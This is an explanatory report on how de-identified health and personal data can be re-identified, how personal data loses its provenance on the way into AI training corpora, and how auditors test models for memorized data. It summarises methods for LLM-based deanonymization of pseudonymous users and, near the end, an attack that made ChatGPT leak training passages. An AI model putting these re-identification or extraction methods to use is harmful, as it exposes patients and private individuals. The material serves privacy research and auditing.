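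Being in a larger dataset makes people only slightly safer. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three location points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million.

Another possible protection is to release only a sample of the records. A record in the sample that matches the person a searcher is looking for might then belong to someone else with the same details. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model to estimate how likely a match is to be correct. They concluded that 15 demographic details would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset. The estimate applies to a searcher who already has all 15 details about a person, and the researchers did not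 identify anyone by name.

Less detailed demographic data does help protect people. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* used activity-tracker data from a national health survey. Using the tracker data and demographic details, an algorithm matched about 95% of adults to their own data from other days of the week. It matched 32% when the demographic details were limited to age and sex.

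### The case against alarm

Most of these studies measured how many people were unique in a dataset, not how many a stranger could name. Someone can have a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code but appear on no public list that includes all three. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that Sweeney later tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA data online for the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney named 241 of these volunteers, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames. The 42% rate is high, but it is well below both Sweeney's and Golle's estimates of the share of people who are unique.

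A second objection is that the best-known attacks used data that nobody had de-identified properly. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks that re-identified people. In the health studies that gave a rate, attackers re-identified 34% of records on average, with a margin of error from zero to 74%. The average has little meaning because the results ranged from 18 of 20 patients in a cancer registry to one patient, Weld, among 135,000.

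Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met an existing standard for de-identification, and only one of those involved health data. HHS commissioned that attack to test Safe Harbor, and the researchers correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 patients (0.013%). By contrast, the data with Weld's record still had full birth dates and ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor prohibits. When AOL published its users' web searches, reporters identified a woman who had searched for her own name and town.

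El Emam and colleagues also insist that an attacker has to verify a match, because several people may fit a record equally well, the record may contain a mistyped birth date, or the attacker's information may be out of date. The review's table lists what appears to be the Netflix attack as having two matches out of 50 people, neither verified.

The reviewers call the evidence insufficient to show whether de-identification works, partly because researchers may not publish failed attacks and criminals are unlikely to publish successful ones. The reviewers also have a stake in the question. They disclosed in *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification. Still, readers can check their counts against the published attacks, and their point about data that nobody had de-identified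 properly seems right. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that Sweeney's work is important but isn't an indictment of de-identification.

### What remains in clinical notes

The Safe Harbor test dates from 2010, before language models could read free text and draw inferences from it. Developers of medical chatbots would most want free text, which is harder to de-identify than a table because identifying details can appear anywhere in it.

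Software does most of this work, and it misses some identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tested two tools built for the task on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The first tool found 76% of them and the second found 80%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, found 96%. The tool that found 76% normally works with a list of each patient's identifiers, which the researchers withheld, so it would probably do better in a hospital.

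The language models removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked, many of them local terms such as abbreviations for the hospital. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all of them identifying. A tool's score may therefore be too high, because the annotations used to score it miss the same identifiers that the tool misses.

Even if the software removes every identifier, a note can describe circumstances that fit only one person. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the example of someone who lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken lift. They still consider the risk very low when approved British researchers work with de-identified notes inside a secure system. That conclusion relies on controls over who can see the notes and what they can do with them, so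 it doesn't apply to notes that a developer has bought and copied into a training corpus.

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match redacted notes to patients' demographic details. After the best of three redaction tools had removed everything it recognized as identifying, the model still matched 9% of notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand. The researchers had chosen notes that originally contained many identifiers, which made matching easier, and they had tens of thousands of other notes to train on. In one case, the patient's age, sex and city were enough because nobody else in the database shared all three.

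### Re-identifying patients from Safe Harbor notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether notes still reveal who a patient is after software removes the Safe Harbor identifiers. They used 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. They argue that even perfect removal leaves clues in the medical content and in remarks about a patient's life. Their example is a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage. The pregnancy implies an adult woman, and the hobby suggests a wealthy neighborhood.

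In the first stage, they trained a small language model to predict six details from a de-identified note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer ZIP code, and the year and month of the note. They then tested it on about 17,000 patients whose notes it hadn't seen. It got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on the other five.

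Predicting a patient's borough from de-identified notes gave an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 from the original notes (0.5 is guessing), so removing the identifiers took away only a small part of the information about where patients lived. Predicting the borough from the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

In the second stage, the researchers used the predictions to search a patient database. They kept everyone who matched, allowing several guesses for a detail where this helped, and assumed an attacker would then pick one person at random. The attacker succeeds only if the right patient is in the group and is the one picked. For example, if a group of 29 people included the right patient 10% of the time, the chance of success would be 10% × 1/29, or about 0.34%.

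The highest chance of success under any setting in the experiment was 0.34%, or about one patient in 300. Guessing the most common value for each detail succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the model made success about 37 times as likely. But among 17,000 patients, the attacker would make only about 58 correct choices and thousands of wrong ones, and couldn't tell which were correct.

Some of the study's assumptions favor the attacker. The database contains every patient, along with their insurance type and note dates, which a voter list wouldn't have. The attacker also has notes with known answers to train on. Other assumptions make the attack weaker than it could be. The model is tiny by current standards, and a real attacker could look through the group for further clues instead of choosing at random, so the researchers consider 0.34% a conservative estimate.

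The first stage is also weaker evidence against Safe Harbor than it may seem. The rule doesn't require hospitals to remove a patient's sex, type of insurance or the year of a note, so a model that recovers them doesn't show that the rule failed. The borough and the month are better tests, because hospitals must remove them.

Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas, and warn that accepting that rate would expose more than 800,000 people. The rate can't be extended that far, because the chance of success depends on how many people fit the predictions, and far more would fit in a national database than in one hospital's.

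### Naming people from what they write online

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied whether language models can identify people who post under pseudonyms. Their first experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, links and account names, but left details such as institutions and interests. An AI agent then searched the web and tried to name the person, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It declined to answer for almost all the others.

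The second experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarized each profile, found similar accounts, compared the most promising ones closely, and rated their confidence in the match. The system answered only when that confidence was high enough. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. The older Netflix method, adapted to compare details like employers and schools, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the close comparison, since searching for similar profiles alone found only 4.4%.

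A larger pool of candidate accounts protected people less than one might hope. As the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the share that the system found at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%.

These results probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. So they also split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two artificial accounts, and tried to match them using only the users' opinions of films. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8%. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

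The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. The researchers suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit, but they couldn't check. They point out that the models did better when given more time to reason, which memorization alone wouldn't explain.

The researchers' estimate of how well their method would work when matches are rare goes further than their evidence. As with the audit tests described earlier, precision depends on how common true matches are. Using Reddit accounts that they had split by date, they estimate that the method would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a second account to find. That would require it to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people who had no second account. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low.

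In the experiment closest to a real release of de-identified text, Lermen and colleagues started from interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The researchers judge that it named nine of these scientists correctly and two wrongly, but they had no answer key and had to check the matches by hand. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish papers about the work they describe.

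### How far the new results answer the critics

Lermen and colleagues largely answer the objection that being unique is different from being identified, because their first agent produced names that the researchers could check against people's true identities. Their work also weakens El Emam and colleagues' argument that attackers are less likely to try if they expect to fail. That argument is reasonable when each attempt takes an expert several hours, but less reassuring when an attempt costs a few dollars and the system can skip the difficult cases.

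The objection about improperly de-identified data still mostly holds. The Hacker News profiles contained details that Safe Harbor would prohibit in a medical record. Jiang and colleagues did use notes from which software had removed the Safe Harbor identifiers, and their 0.34% is about 25 times the rate in the government's 2010 test. But the 2010 rate counts patients whom researchers correctly re-identified, while the 0.34% is a calculated probability that assumes access to a complete patient database.

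Neither study gave a capable agent properly de-identified notes and counted how many patients it could name from public sources, which would be the most informative experiment. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might do this, but they didn't test it. Until someone does, it seems likely that a stranger would fail to name most patients from a short Safe Harbor record.

An average can hide large differences between patients, however. The risk is higher for someone with a rare disease, an accident that made the news, or a public account where they discuss their illness. It is probably also higher for people who have written a lot. Over many months, a client's messages to a therapist may mention a job, a town, a divorce and the ages of the children. With the names removed, these messages would resemble the Reddit and Hacker News posts more than a table of hospital stays, and Safe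 Harbor's list doesn't include most of these details.

### What "de-identified" means in a provenance record

In a developer's records, "de-identified" usually means that someone applied a certain method to a batch of notes on a certain date. Even an accurate label can be a poor guide to the risk today, because software gets better at drawing inferences from the notes and more information becomes available to compare them with. If a patient starts a blog about her rare disease in 2026, she becomes easier to identify in notes that a hospital sold in 2015.

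Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, complained in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that "we still practice de-identification as interpreted in 1996," the year Congress passed HIPAA. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, data is either identified or de-identified, and a hospital doesn't have to test it again when better methods appear.

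A more useful provenance record would include the date of de-identification, the standard, the software and its version, and the quasi-identifiers that remain. It would also show whether anyone had tried to re-identify people in the data, and with what methods and outside information. An auditor could then judge whether that test was out of date and, if the developer had kept a copy of the data, repeat it with current methods. With only the word "de-identified", the auditor can't tell whether the notes were de-identified through careful expert review last year or by an old program that missed a fifth of the identifiers.

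## How personal data enters training corpora and loses its record of origin

A hospital's record of how it de-identified its notes helps an auditor only if the record stays with the notes until someone trains a model on them. Data often changes hands several times before then. A company may pass it on without written terms, and a crawler may copy a photo without the page that explained it. Researchers who reuse one another's datasets can repeat a mistaken description of the source.

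### OkCupid's photos

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the facial-recognition company Clarifai, asked a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid for access to its data. "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this," he wrote in an email, according to court documents quoted in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, but the two companies did no business with each other, and Clarifai didn't pay for the data or provide any service in return. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with a few kinds of recipient, such as service providers and business partners, or if it first gave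 users a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai was none of the permitted kinds of recipient and that OkCupid never told its users it had shared their data.

OkCupid and Clarifai both knew where the photos came from, but OkCupid shared them without a formal agreement or any restrictions on their use. An auditor who later examined Clarifai's training data would have found no contract showing whether the company could train facial-recognition models on the photos, how long it could keep them, or whether it could pass them on.

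The *New York Times* reported in July 2019 that Clarifai had used OkCupid photos to build a face database. Clarifai's CEO, Matt Zeiler, said OkCupid's founders had given him access, according to Global Dating Insights' *AI Company Clarifai Hit With Lawsuit Over OkCupid “Face Database”*. But when users asked OkCupid, the company denied having released their information to Clarifai. A user who compared the two accounts could not have told which was right. Jordan Stein, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Clarifai under Illinois's biometric privacy law, thought an OkCupid investor had helped the company get the images.

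The FTC opened an investigation after the article, but reaching a settlement took almost seven years. In May 2022 the agency asked a court to make OkCupid's parent company, Match Group, hand over documents about the transfer, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The FTC won that dispute and announced the settlement on March 30, 2026.

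The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, and it lasts 20 years. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. They don't have to pay a penalty, notify the users whose photos they shared, or ask Clarifai to delete anything. The order requires them to keep records of revenue, privacy complaints and their compliance, but it doesn't specifically require a list of the companies that receive users' data.

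The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web, citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that Clarifai certified to the agency on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data. It didn't say how long the models had been in use. If Clarifai's statements are accurate, the deletion removed the evidence an outsider would need to identify whose photos were used to train the models, unless OkCupid kept a list of what it sent.

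### From a web page to a table of links

The FTC could question two companies about one transfer, but a web crawl collects material from millions of sites, most of which never deal with the developer. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) followed this process for CommonPool, the image dataset mentioned earlier. Researchers released it in April 2023, and it has 12.8 billion images, each paired with a short text.

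CommonPool's makers started with Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022. They extracted each image's address and alt text, a description that site owners attach for people who can't see the image. They downloaded 16.8 billion images from those addresses, filtered out sexual and toxic material, and ran face-detection software. They also removed images that appeared in the tests they planned to use.

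They then released a table of links instead of the images. Each row has an image's address, its text, and other details such as its size and the position of any detected faces. To get the images, a user runs a program that downloads whatever it finds at each address.

Suppose a mother posts a photo of her son in a hospital bed on a blog for relatives and asks people not to share it. The photo's alt text gives his name and illness. Common Crawl saves the page, including her request. CommonPool's table keeps the image's address and alt text but leaves out the page. A developer who downloads the photo can read the boy's name and diagnosis but can't see that it came from a family blog or that his mother asked people not to share it. Hong and colleagues found a similar real image of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and health condition in the caption.

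The image's address is often a poor substitute for the page, because many images are on hosting sites where anyone could have uploaded them. Hong and colleagues traced a military document containing a person's US Social Security number to a social media account in that person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the image from the dataset.

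Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a robots.txt file, but this request can also get lost. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but many sites added restrictions on AI crawlers only from 2023 onwards, after Common Crawl had made the copies that CommonPool used. The program that downloads CommonPool's images doesn't check the current robots.txt files, although by default it respects a separate tag that owners can attach to individual images.

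Cameras can store the time, the place and the owner's name inside an image file, and the download program saves this information. The auditors examined 5,000 images with location tags and found exact coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of those with coordinates also included someone's full name. These tags could help an auditor trace a photo, but they also make it easier for a stranger to find the person who took it.

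### Résumés and unblurred faces

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries, or one in every thousand. They used software to read the text in the images and searched it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", which produced 3,634 images that they could download. Removing illegible documents and obvious fakes left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as a middle name, job title or university, with a public profile or news story.

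Scaling up by a thousand gives about 168,000 such images in the whole dataset. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimate between 136,000 and 200,000, and they report the lower figure as "at least" 136,000. The true number of résumés is probably higher, since the search would have missed many in other languages and those of people with no public profile. But the estimate may count some people more than once, because it counts images and some résumés appeared on several sites.

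The résumés included home addresses, dates of birth, government ID numbers and, in some cases, disabilities. Of the 168, 134 came from three web domains: bing.net (Microsoft's search engine), pinimg.com (Pinterest) and slidesharecdn.com (the document-sharing site SlideShare). An auditor who found a URL from one of these domains in a training record would know which server had supplied the image, but not who had first put the résumé online or why.

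The researchers also tested CommonPool's main privacy protection. By default, the download program blurs every face whose position is in the table, though users can turn this off. The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images, and it reported faces in 1,445 where the original software had found none. They checked these by hand and found real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes.

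If the same share, 0.854%, holds for the whole dataset, the program would leave faces unblurred in about 109 million images. The researchers put the range at 100 million to 119 million. The estimate excludes images in which the original software found only some of the faces, and any faces that both detectors missed. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, though, so it would be hard to recognize someone from the face alone.

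The audit is strong evidence that this kind of personal information is in the dataset, but much weaker evidence about health data. Software flagged medical information in about 8,900 captions in the sample, but the researchers found that many of its flags for personal information were wrong. The audit also doesn't show which models were trained on the images. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times, but companies often don't disclose their training data, and Hong and colleagues couldn't determine whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool.

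### Why copies of the same dataset differ

A dataset released as links depends on other people's websites staying the same. CommonPool's makers kept only images they could download, so almost all of the links would have worked when the dataset was new. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample of 12.8 million no longer worked, and the auditors could download only about 10.1 million images.

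Dead links caused 35.4% of the failures, more than any other problem. Sites refused permission in another 19.0%. Some of the refused images still opened when the researchers visited the addresses themselves, which suggests that the sites had recognized the download program as a crawler and blocked it. A few failures may have come from the researchers' own connection.

Specsserver.com supplied 0.4% of CommonPool (about 51 million images), and none of the sampled images from the site could be downloaded. The site now has a login page. If that page already existed when CommonPool's makers collected the images, the images may not count as "publicly available" under state privacy laws, but the table doesn't include the information needed to settle this.

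The images that failed to download were slightly larger on average and had slightly more faces than those that still worked, so the missing images are not quite a random selection. A site can also put a different picture at the same address. CommonPool's table includes a hash of each image, so a user who checks it can detect the replacement.

The entry "trained on CommonPool" is an incomplete provenance record, even when accurate. An auditor also needs to know when the developer downloaded the images, which links worked at the time, and whether face blurring was on. Suppose a woman's photo was online in 2023 and she took it down in 2024. An auditor who downloads CommonPool today won't get the photo, but a developer who used the dataset in 2023 may well have trained on it. The caption and the broken link would still be in the dataset's table, so the auditor would know there had been an image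 to look for. To find out whether the developer had downloaded it, the auditor would need the developer's own copy of the dataset or its download logs.

### A patient's photographs in LAION-5B

CommonPool followed the design of LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of about five billion image-text pairs that was also released as a table of links. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, on parts of LAION-5B. Its makers acknowledged that it contained personal information and offered a search tool that let people find their own images and ask for their removal.

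A patient found photographs from her medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the photographs was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images".

The reply was accurate about where the files were, and removing them from the website would have stopped new downloads but not affected existing copies. The reply also left the patient to deal with a website that might not answer, about photographs she may never have agreed to put online. LAION's developers hosted none of the images, but they could have removed the links. After a researcher found child sexual abuse images in the dataset, they withdrew it in December 2023 and released a version without the links to that material in August 2024.

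To remove her photographs completely, the patient would have to contact the website, the dataset's makers and everyone who had downloaded the photographs. Nobody could tell her who had downloaded them, because a table of links has no list of its users. She was also unusual in finding the photographs at all. The search tool's website has since gone offline, although its code is still available.

### Patient questions from HealthCareMagic

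Text datasets can lose their history differently, as successive groups of researchers copy them. In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients ask doctors questions, to build a medical chatbot. They wanted real conversations because patients describe symptoms casually, and they expected artificial ones to be less varied and realistic.

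The researchers removed doctors' replies that contained errors and conversations that were too short. They also erased anything that identified the patient or the doctor, and corrected the grammar with a program called LanguageTool. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA on the result and published the dataset for others to use.

The researchers mention privacy in their account of the collection, but not whether patients had consented to this use or whether the website's terms allowed it. They also don't explain how they found the identifying details or what standard they applied. An auditor would have to get this information from the researchers or the website.

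These conversations may also have reached the model before fine-tuning. Meta had pre-trained LLaMA, ChatDoctor's base model, partly on Common Crawl. If HealthCareMagic's pages were open to crawlers, the same patient's question could have been in both the pre-training and fine-tuning data.

Later researchers have used the dataset in very different ways:

- *ECG-LM*, a model that interprets heart traces, trained on it to improve its conversation with patients.
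- *BRIDGE* (2025) uses it as a test, in which a model has to write the doctor's reply to a patient's question.
- *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of a patient's problem, took 113 of its 500 cases from it.
- Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on some of its 112,165 records to try out a membership test.

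The first two uses conflict. A model trained on the HealthCareMagic conversations may do well on that part of *BRIDGE* because it has memorized the doctors' replies, so anyone comparing models on the test needs to know which of them were trained on the data. A developer who got the conversations as part of a larger medical collection might not realize that its model was trained on them.

The description of the source also changed when the conversations were reused. *Exploring the effectiveness of instruction tuning in biomedical language processing* used 50,000 of them in a new training set and describes them as coming from "the ChatDoctor website". But ChatDoctor was Li and colleagues' chatbot, and the patients had written to HealthCareMagic. An auditor who relied on this description would approach the wrong organization about consent. A patient who searched the new dataset's documentation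 for HealthCareMagic might not find it.

The conversations may have contributed to the mistake. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) reproduces a doctor's reply that thanks the patient for a query "to Chat Doctor". The doctor must have written the reply before the chatbot existed, since the chatbot was trained on these conversations. Someone preparing the dataset probably replaced the website's name with the chatbot's. This seems to have put a false origin into the text, although removing a company's name can look like a sensible privacy measure.

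The same study also shows why an auditor needs the record of changes. It examines whether search systems respond differently to patients who write in African American Language than to those who use mainstream English, and some of its examples are real posts from the dataset. Li and colleagues had already run the conversations through grammar correction, which may have altered some of the features that distinguish the two varieties. A researcher who knew only that these were "real patient questions" would have no reason to check. The correction could also keep a patient from finding her own sentence with an exact search.

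### Missing and wrong licenses

A dataset's license is supposed to state what users may do with the data, and it is often the only part of the terms that accompanies the data. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who document training datasets, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. The audit found that licenses on popular dataset-hosting sites were missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates were above 50%.

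Such errors can arise without bad intent. If someone combines ten datasets and uploads the collection under one permissive license, a user may never learn that one was licensed only for research. Anyone who builds on the collection will then pass on the wrong terms.

Those figures are now three years old, and the hosting sites' records may have improved. In 2024 the group reported that within about a year, website owners had used robots.txt to bar AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset derived from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Copies of C4 made before the change still contain that text with no sign that the owners now object, a further problem that better license labels would not solve.

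A developer can record a dataset's license correctly and still be wrong about its right to use every image in the dataset. CommonPool's makers released it under CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use, although they said that it was for academic research and that they didn't condone using it for deployed models. The license covers only the table of links, and the photographers and companies that own the images may not have licensed them.

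Licenses like this one also deal mainly with copyright, so they aren't evidence that a patient agreed to anything. Li and colleagues could let other researchers reuse their work on the HealthCareMagic conversations, but they couldn't consent for the people who wrote the questions.

### Sold records and conversations with chatbots

Companies also buy and license health data for AI. In April 2025 Tempus, an American company that tests cancer patients' tumors and licenses de-identified records, announced agreements worth $200 million with the drugmaker AstraZeneca and the AI company Pathos to develop a cancer model using Tempus's data. Such deals usually come with a contract, so the buyer, unlike Clarifai, should have a record of the terms. But de-identified records are harder to link to patients, and a patient can't tell from the announcement whether her own were included.

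Hospitals can also train models on their own patients' messages. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes a dataset from the patient portal of a large academic hospital in the eastern United States. The researchers assembled 146,000 exchanges, in which a patient wrote and a clinician replied, from 610,000 messages sent between January 2020 and September 2024. They set aside 144,000 exchanges for training. Each exchange included a summary of the patient's chart, including age range, gender, current health problems, medications and up to ten recent visits or procedures.

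The hospital is well placed to trace these exchanges because it has the original messages in its own system. Outsiders would have more difficulty, partly because the published description doesn't name the hospital. The data is also hard to share, because a chart summary listing ten recent visits could easily single out a patient even without her name.

The rules that protect well-documented hospital data also make it hard to obtain, while the HealthCareMagic conversations, whose origins are much less well documented, are available to anyone. *CARE-Bench* describes its ideal source as conversations from patient portals or telehealth services, with patients' consent and permission to publish. Because privacy, licensing and ethics review make such data difficult to release, the benchmark instead uses medical dialogues that were already accessible, including HealthCareMagic's. This difficulty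 may help explain why researchers still use the HealthCareMagic conversations three years after Li and colleagues published them.

Chatbot companies can collect conversations about health directly from their users. In 2025 a Stanford team led by Jennifer King examined the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers. All six appeared to train on users' conversations by default, and the data could include health information and uploaded files. Hong and colleagues cite research that found personal information in ChatGPT conversations.

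A privacy policy is weaker evidence than the FTC had about OkCupid. It can show that a company allows itself to train on conversations, but not that any particular conversation went into a corpus. The company may have filtered out medical topics, removed names or used only a small sample, and the policy may not mention it. Policies also change, so an auditor would need the version that applied on the day the user wrote, and that user's settings.

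A company's own records may not show where personal information in its training data came from. For example, a man might paste his mother's hospital discharge letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. If the company later trains on the conversation, its records could correctly list the source as a user who had left the training setting on, but they would not show that the letter came from a hospital or that the patient it describes had never used the chatbot.

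## Testing for memorized and leaked data when the corpus is unknown

If a company trains a chatbot on a patient's discharge letter, parts of the letter could later appear in an answer to a stranger. An auditor who can't search the corpus can still prompt the model and check its outputs for such leaks. If an output contains a true statement about a patient, the auditor still has to show that it came from the training data.

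### Extractable and discoverable memorization

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization. A training text is extractably memorized if someone without access to the corpus can find a prompt that makes the model output it. It is discoverably memorized if the model correctly continues it when given its opening. Researchers commonly test for discoverable memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it produces the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

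An auditor looking for a client's message about her divorce can run this test if they have a copy of the message. Otherwise, they can only generate a large amount of text, usually from short, unrelated openings, and hope to recognize something in it.

Prompting a model with the real opening of a passage and prompting it with unrelated text each reveal memorized passages that the other misses. Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 16,600 passages from the public training corpus of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. The model completed 5,010 of the passages when given their real openings. Generating several hundred billion tokens from unrelated openings produced 1,799 of those 5,010, plus 618 passages that the model had failed to complete from their real openings.

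### How many tries it takes

The result also depends on how the model selects each token. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Chatbots usually sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a memorized text may appear on one try and not on the next.

The probability q that a single sample reproduces a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, q is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Greedy decoding would reproduce this text every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable.

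If each sample has probability q of reproducing the text, then n independent samples all fail to reproduce it with probability (1 − q)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.001, an auditor needs about 693 samples for an even chance of seeing the text, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. An auditor who stopped after 100 samples would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and might wrongly report that the model hadn't memorized it.

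### Memorized or just predictable

A match, like a low loss, may only show that the text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should always run the same test on similar texts that were not in the corpus. The model can't have memorized those texts, so its success on them shows how well it can do by prediction alone.

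One test for memorization used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from articles dated after training. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. An auditor who tested only the training passages would have counted the full 7.54% as memorized, though the model could have predicted about a quarter of those continuations without memorizing them. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens instead of 10, the rate for training passages fell to 0.74%. Only one later passage matched, and it turned out to have been in the corpus.

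The researchers also compared books that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability the model gave any passage of the newer book. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but much of that text would almost never appear in an output. Some thresholds were so low that someone drawing a thousand samples a second would need several times the age of the universe to see a passage that barely met them. With 100,000 tries per passage, a user could expect to extract about 12% of the book word for word.

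Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization. The model must give the text a higher probability than prediction alone would explain, and a user must be able to produce it in a realistic number of tries. This distinction makes sense for a patient, since a note that no one can get the model to write does not leak through its outputs. The note might still leak through token probabilities, if an outsider can see them and use them to test whether it was in the training data.

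This comparison also depends on provenance, because the auditor needs texts that were definitely not in the corpus. Even a new book can fail this requirement by quoting older text. The researchers compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove the quotations first. For a counselling app, the auditor could use messages that clients wrote after the model's training ended, provided the developer discloses that date.

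### What each measure needs from the corpus

To test for discoverable memorization, the auditor prompts the model with the opening of the suspect text, which must come from either the corpus or another copy. A copy in the patient's original words might not work if someone edited the text before training, as happened with the HealthCareMagic conversations.

An auditor can prompt a model with text unrelated to its training corpus, but still needs that corpus, or a good substitute, to confirm that an output is training data. Calculating a memorization rate also requires knowing how much relevant text the corpus contains. If a model reproduces 40 counselling messages, they could be a tenth of the counselling messages in its corpus or a tiny fraction of them. The auditor can instead report the share of the model's output that matches known text, but this can mislead. Nasr and colleagues point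 out that a model that repeated one memorized passage thousands of times would score very high on this measure while revealing almost nothing.

Researchers often avoid these problems by training a model on known data and testing how much of it the model memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) does this with models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Accurate pre-training data wasn't available for the existing large models, so the study fine-tuned them on known data and measured how much of it could be extracted. The results show what such models can leak, but not what the released versions have memorized from their original corpora.

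*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines counterfactual memorization as the difference between how well models perform on a record when their training data includes it and when it doesn't. This definition comes closest to showing that the record itself caused the difference. But measuring it takes even more access because it requires training models on different subsets of the corpus. In practice, only the developer could do this.

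### Checking a closed model against the web

Nasr and colleagues found a partial substitute for the corpus when they tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI had not disclosed. The model almost never copied long passages in response to ordinary requests. But the researchers found an unusual kind of request that made it stop responding in its usual chatbot style, and they used it to extract more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200.

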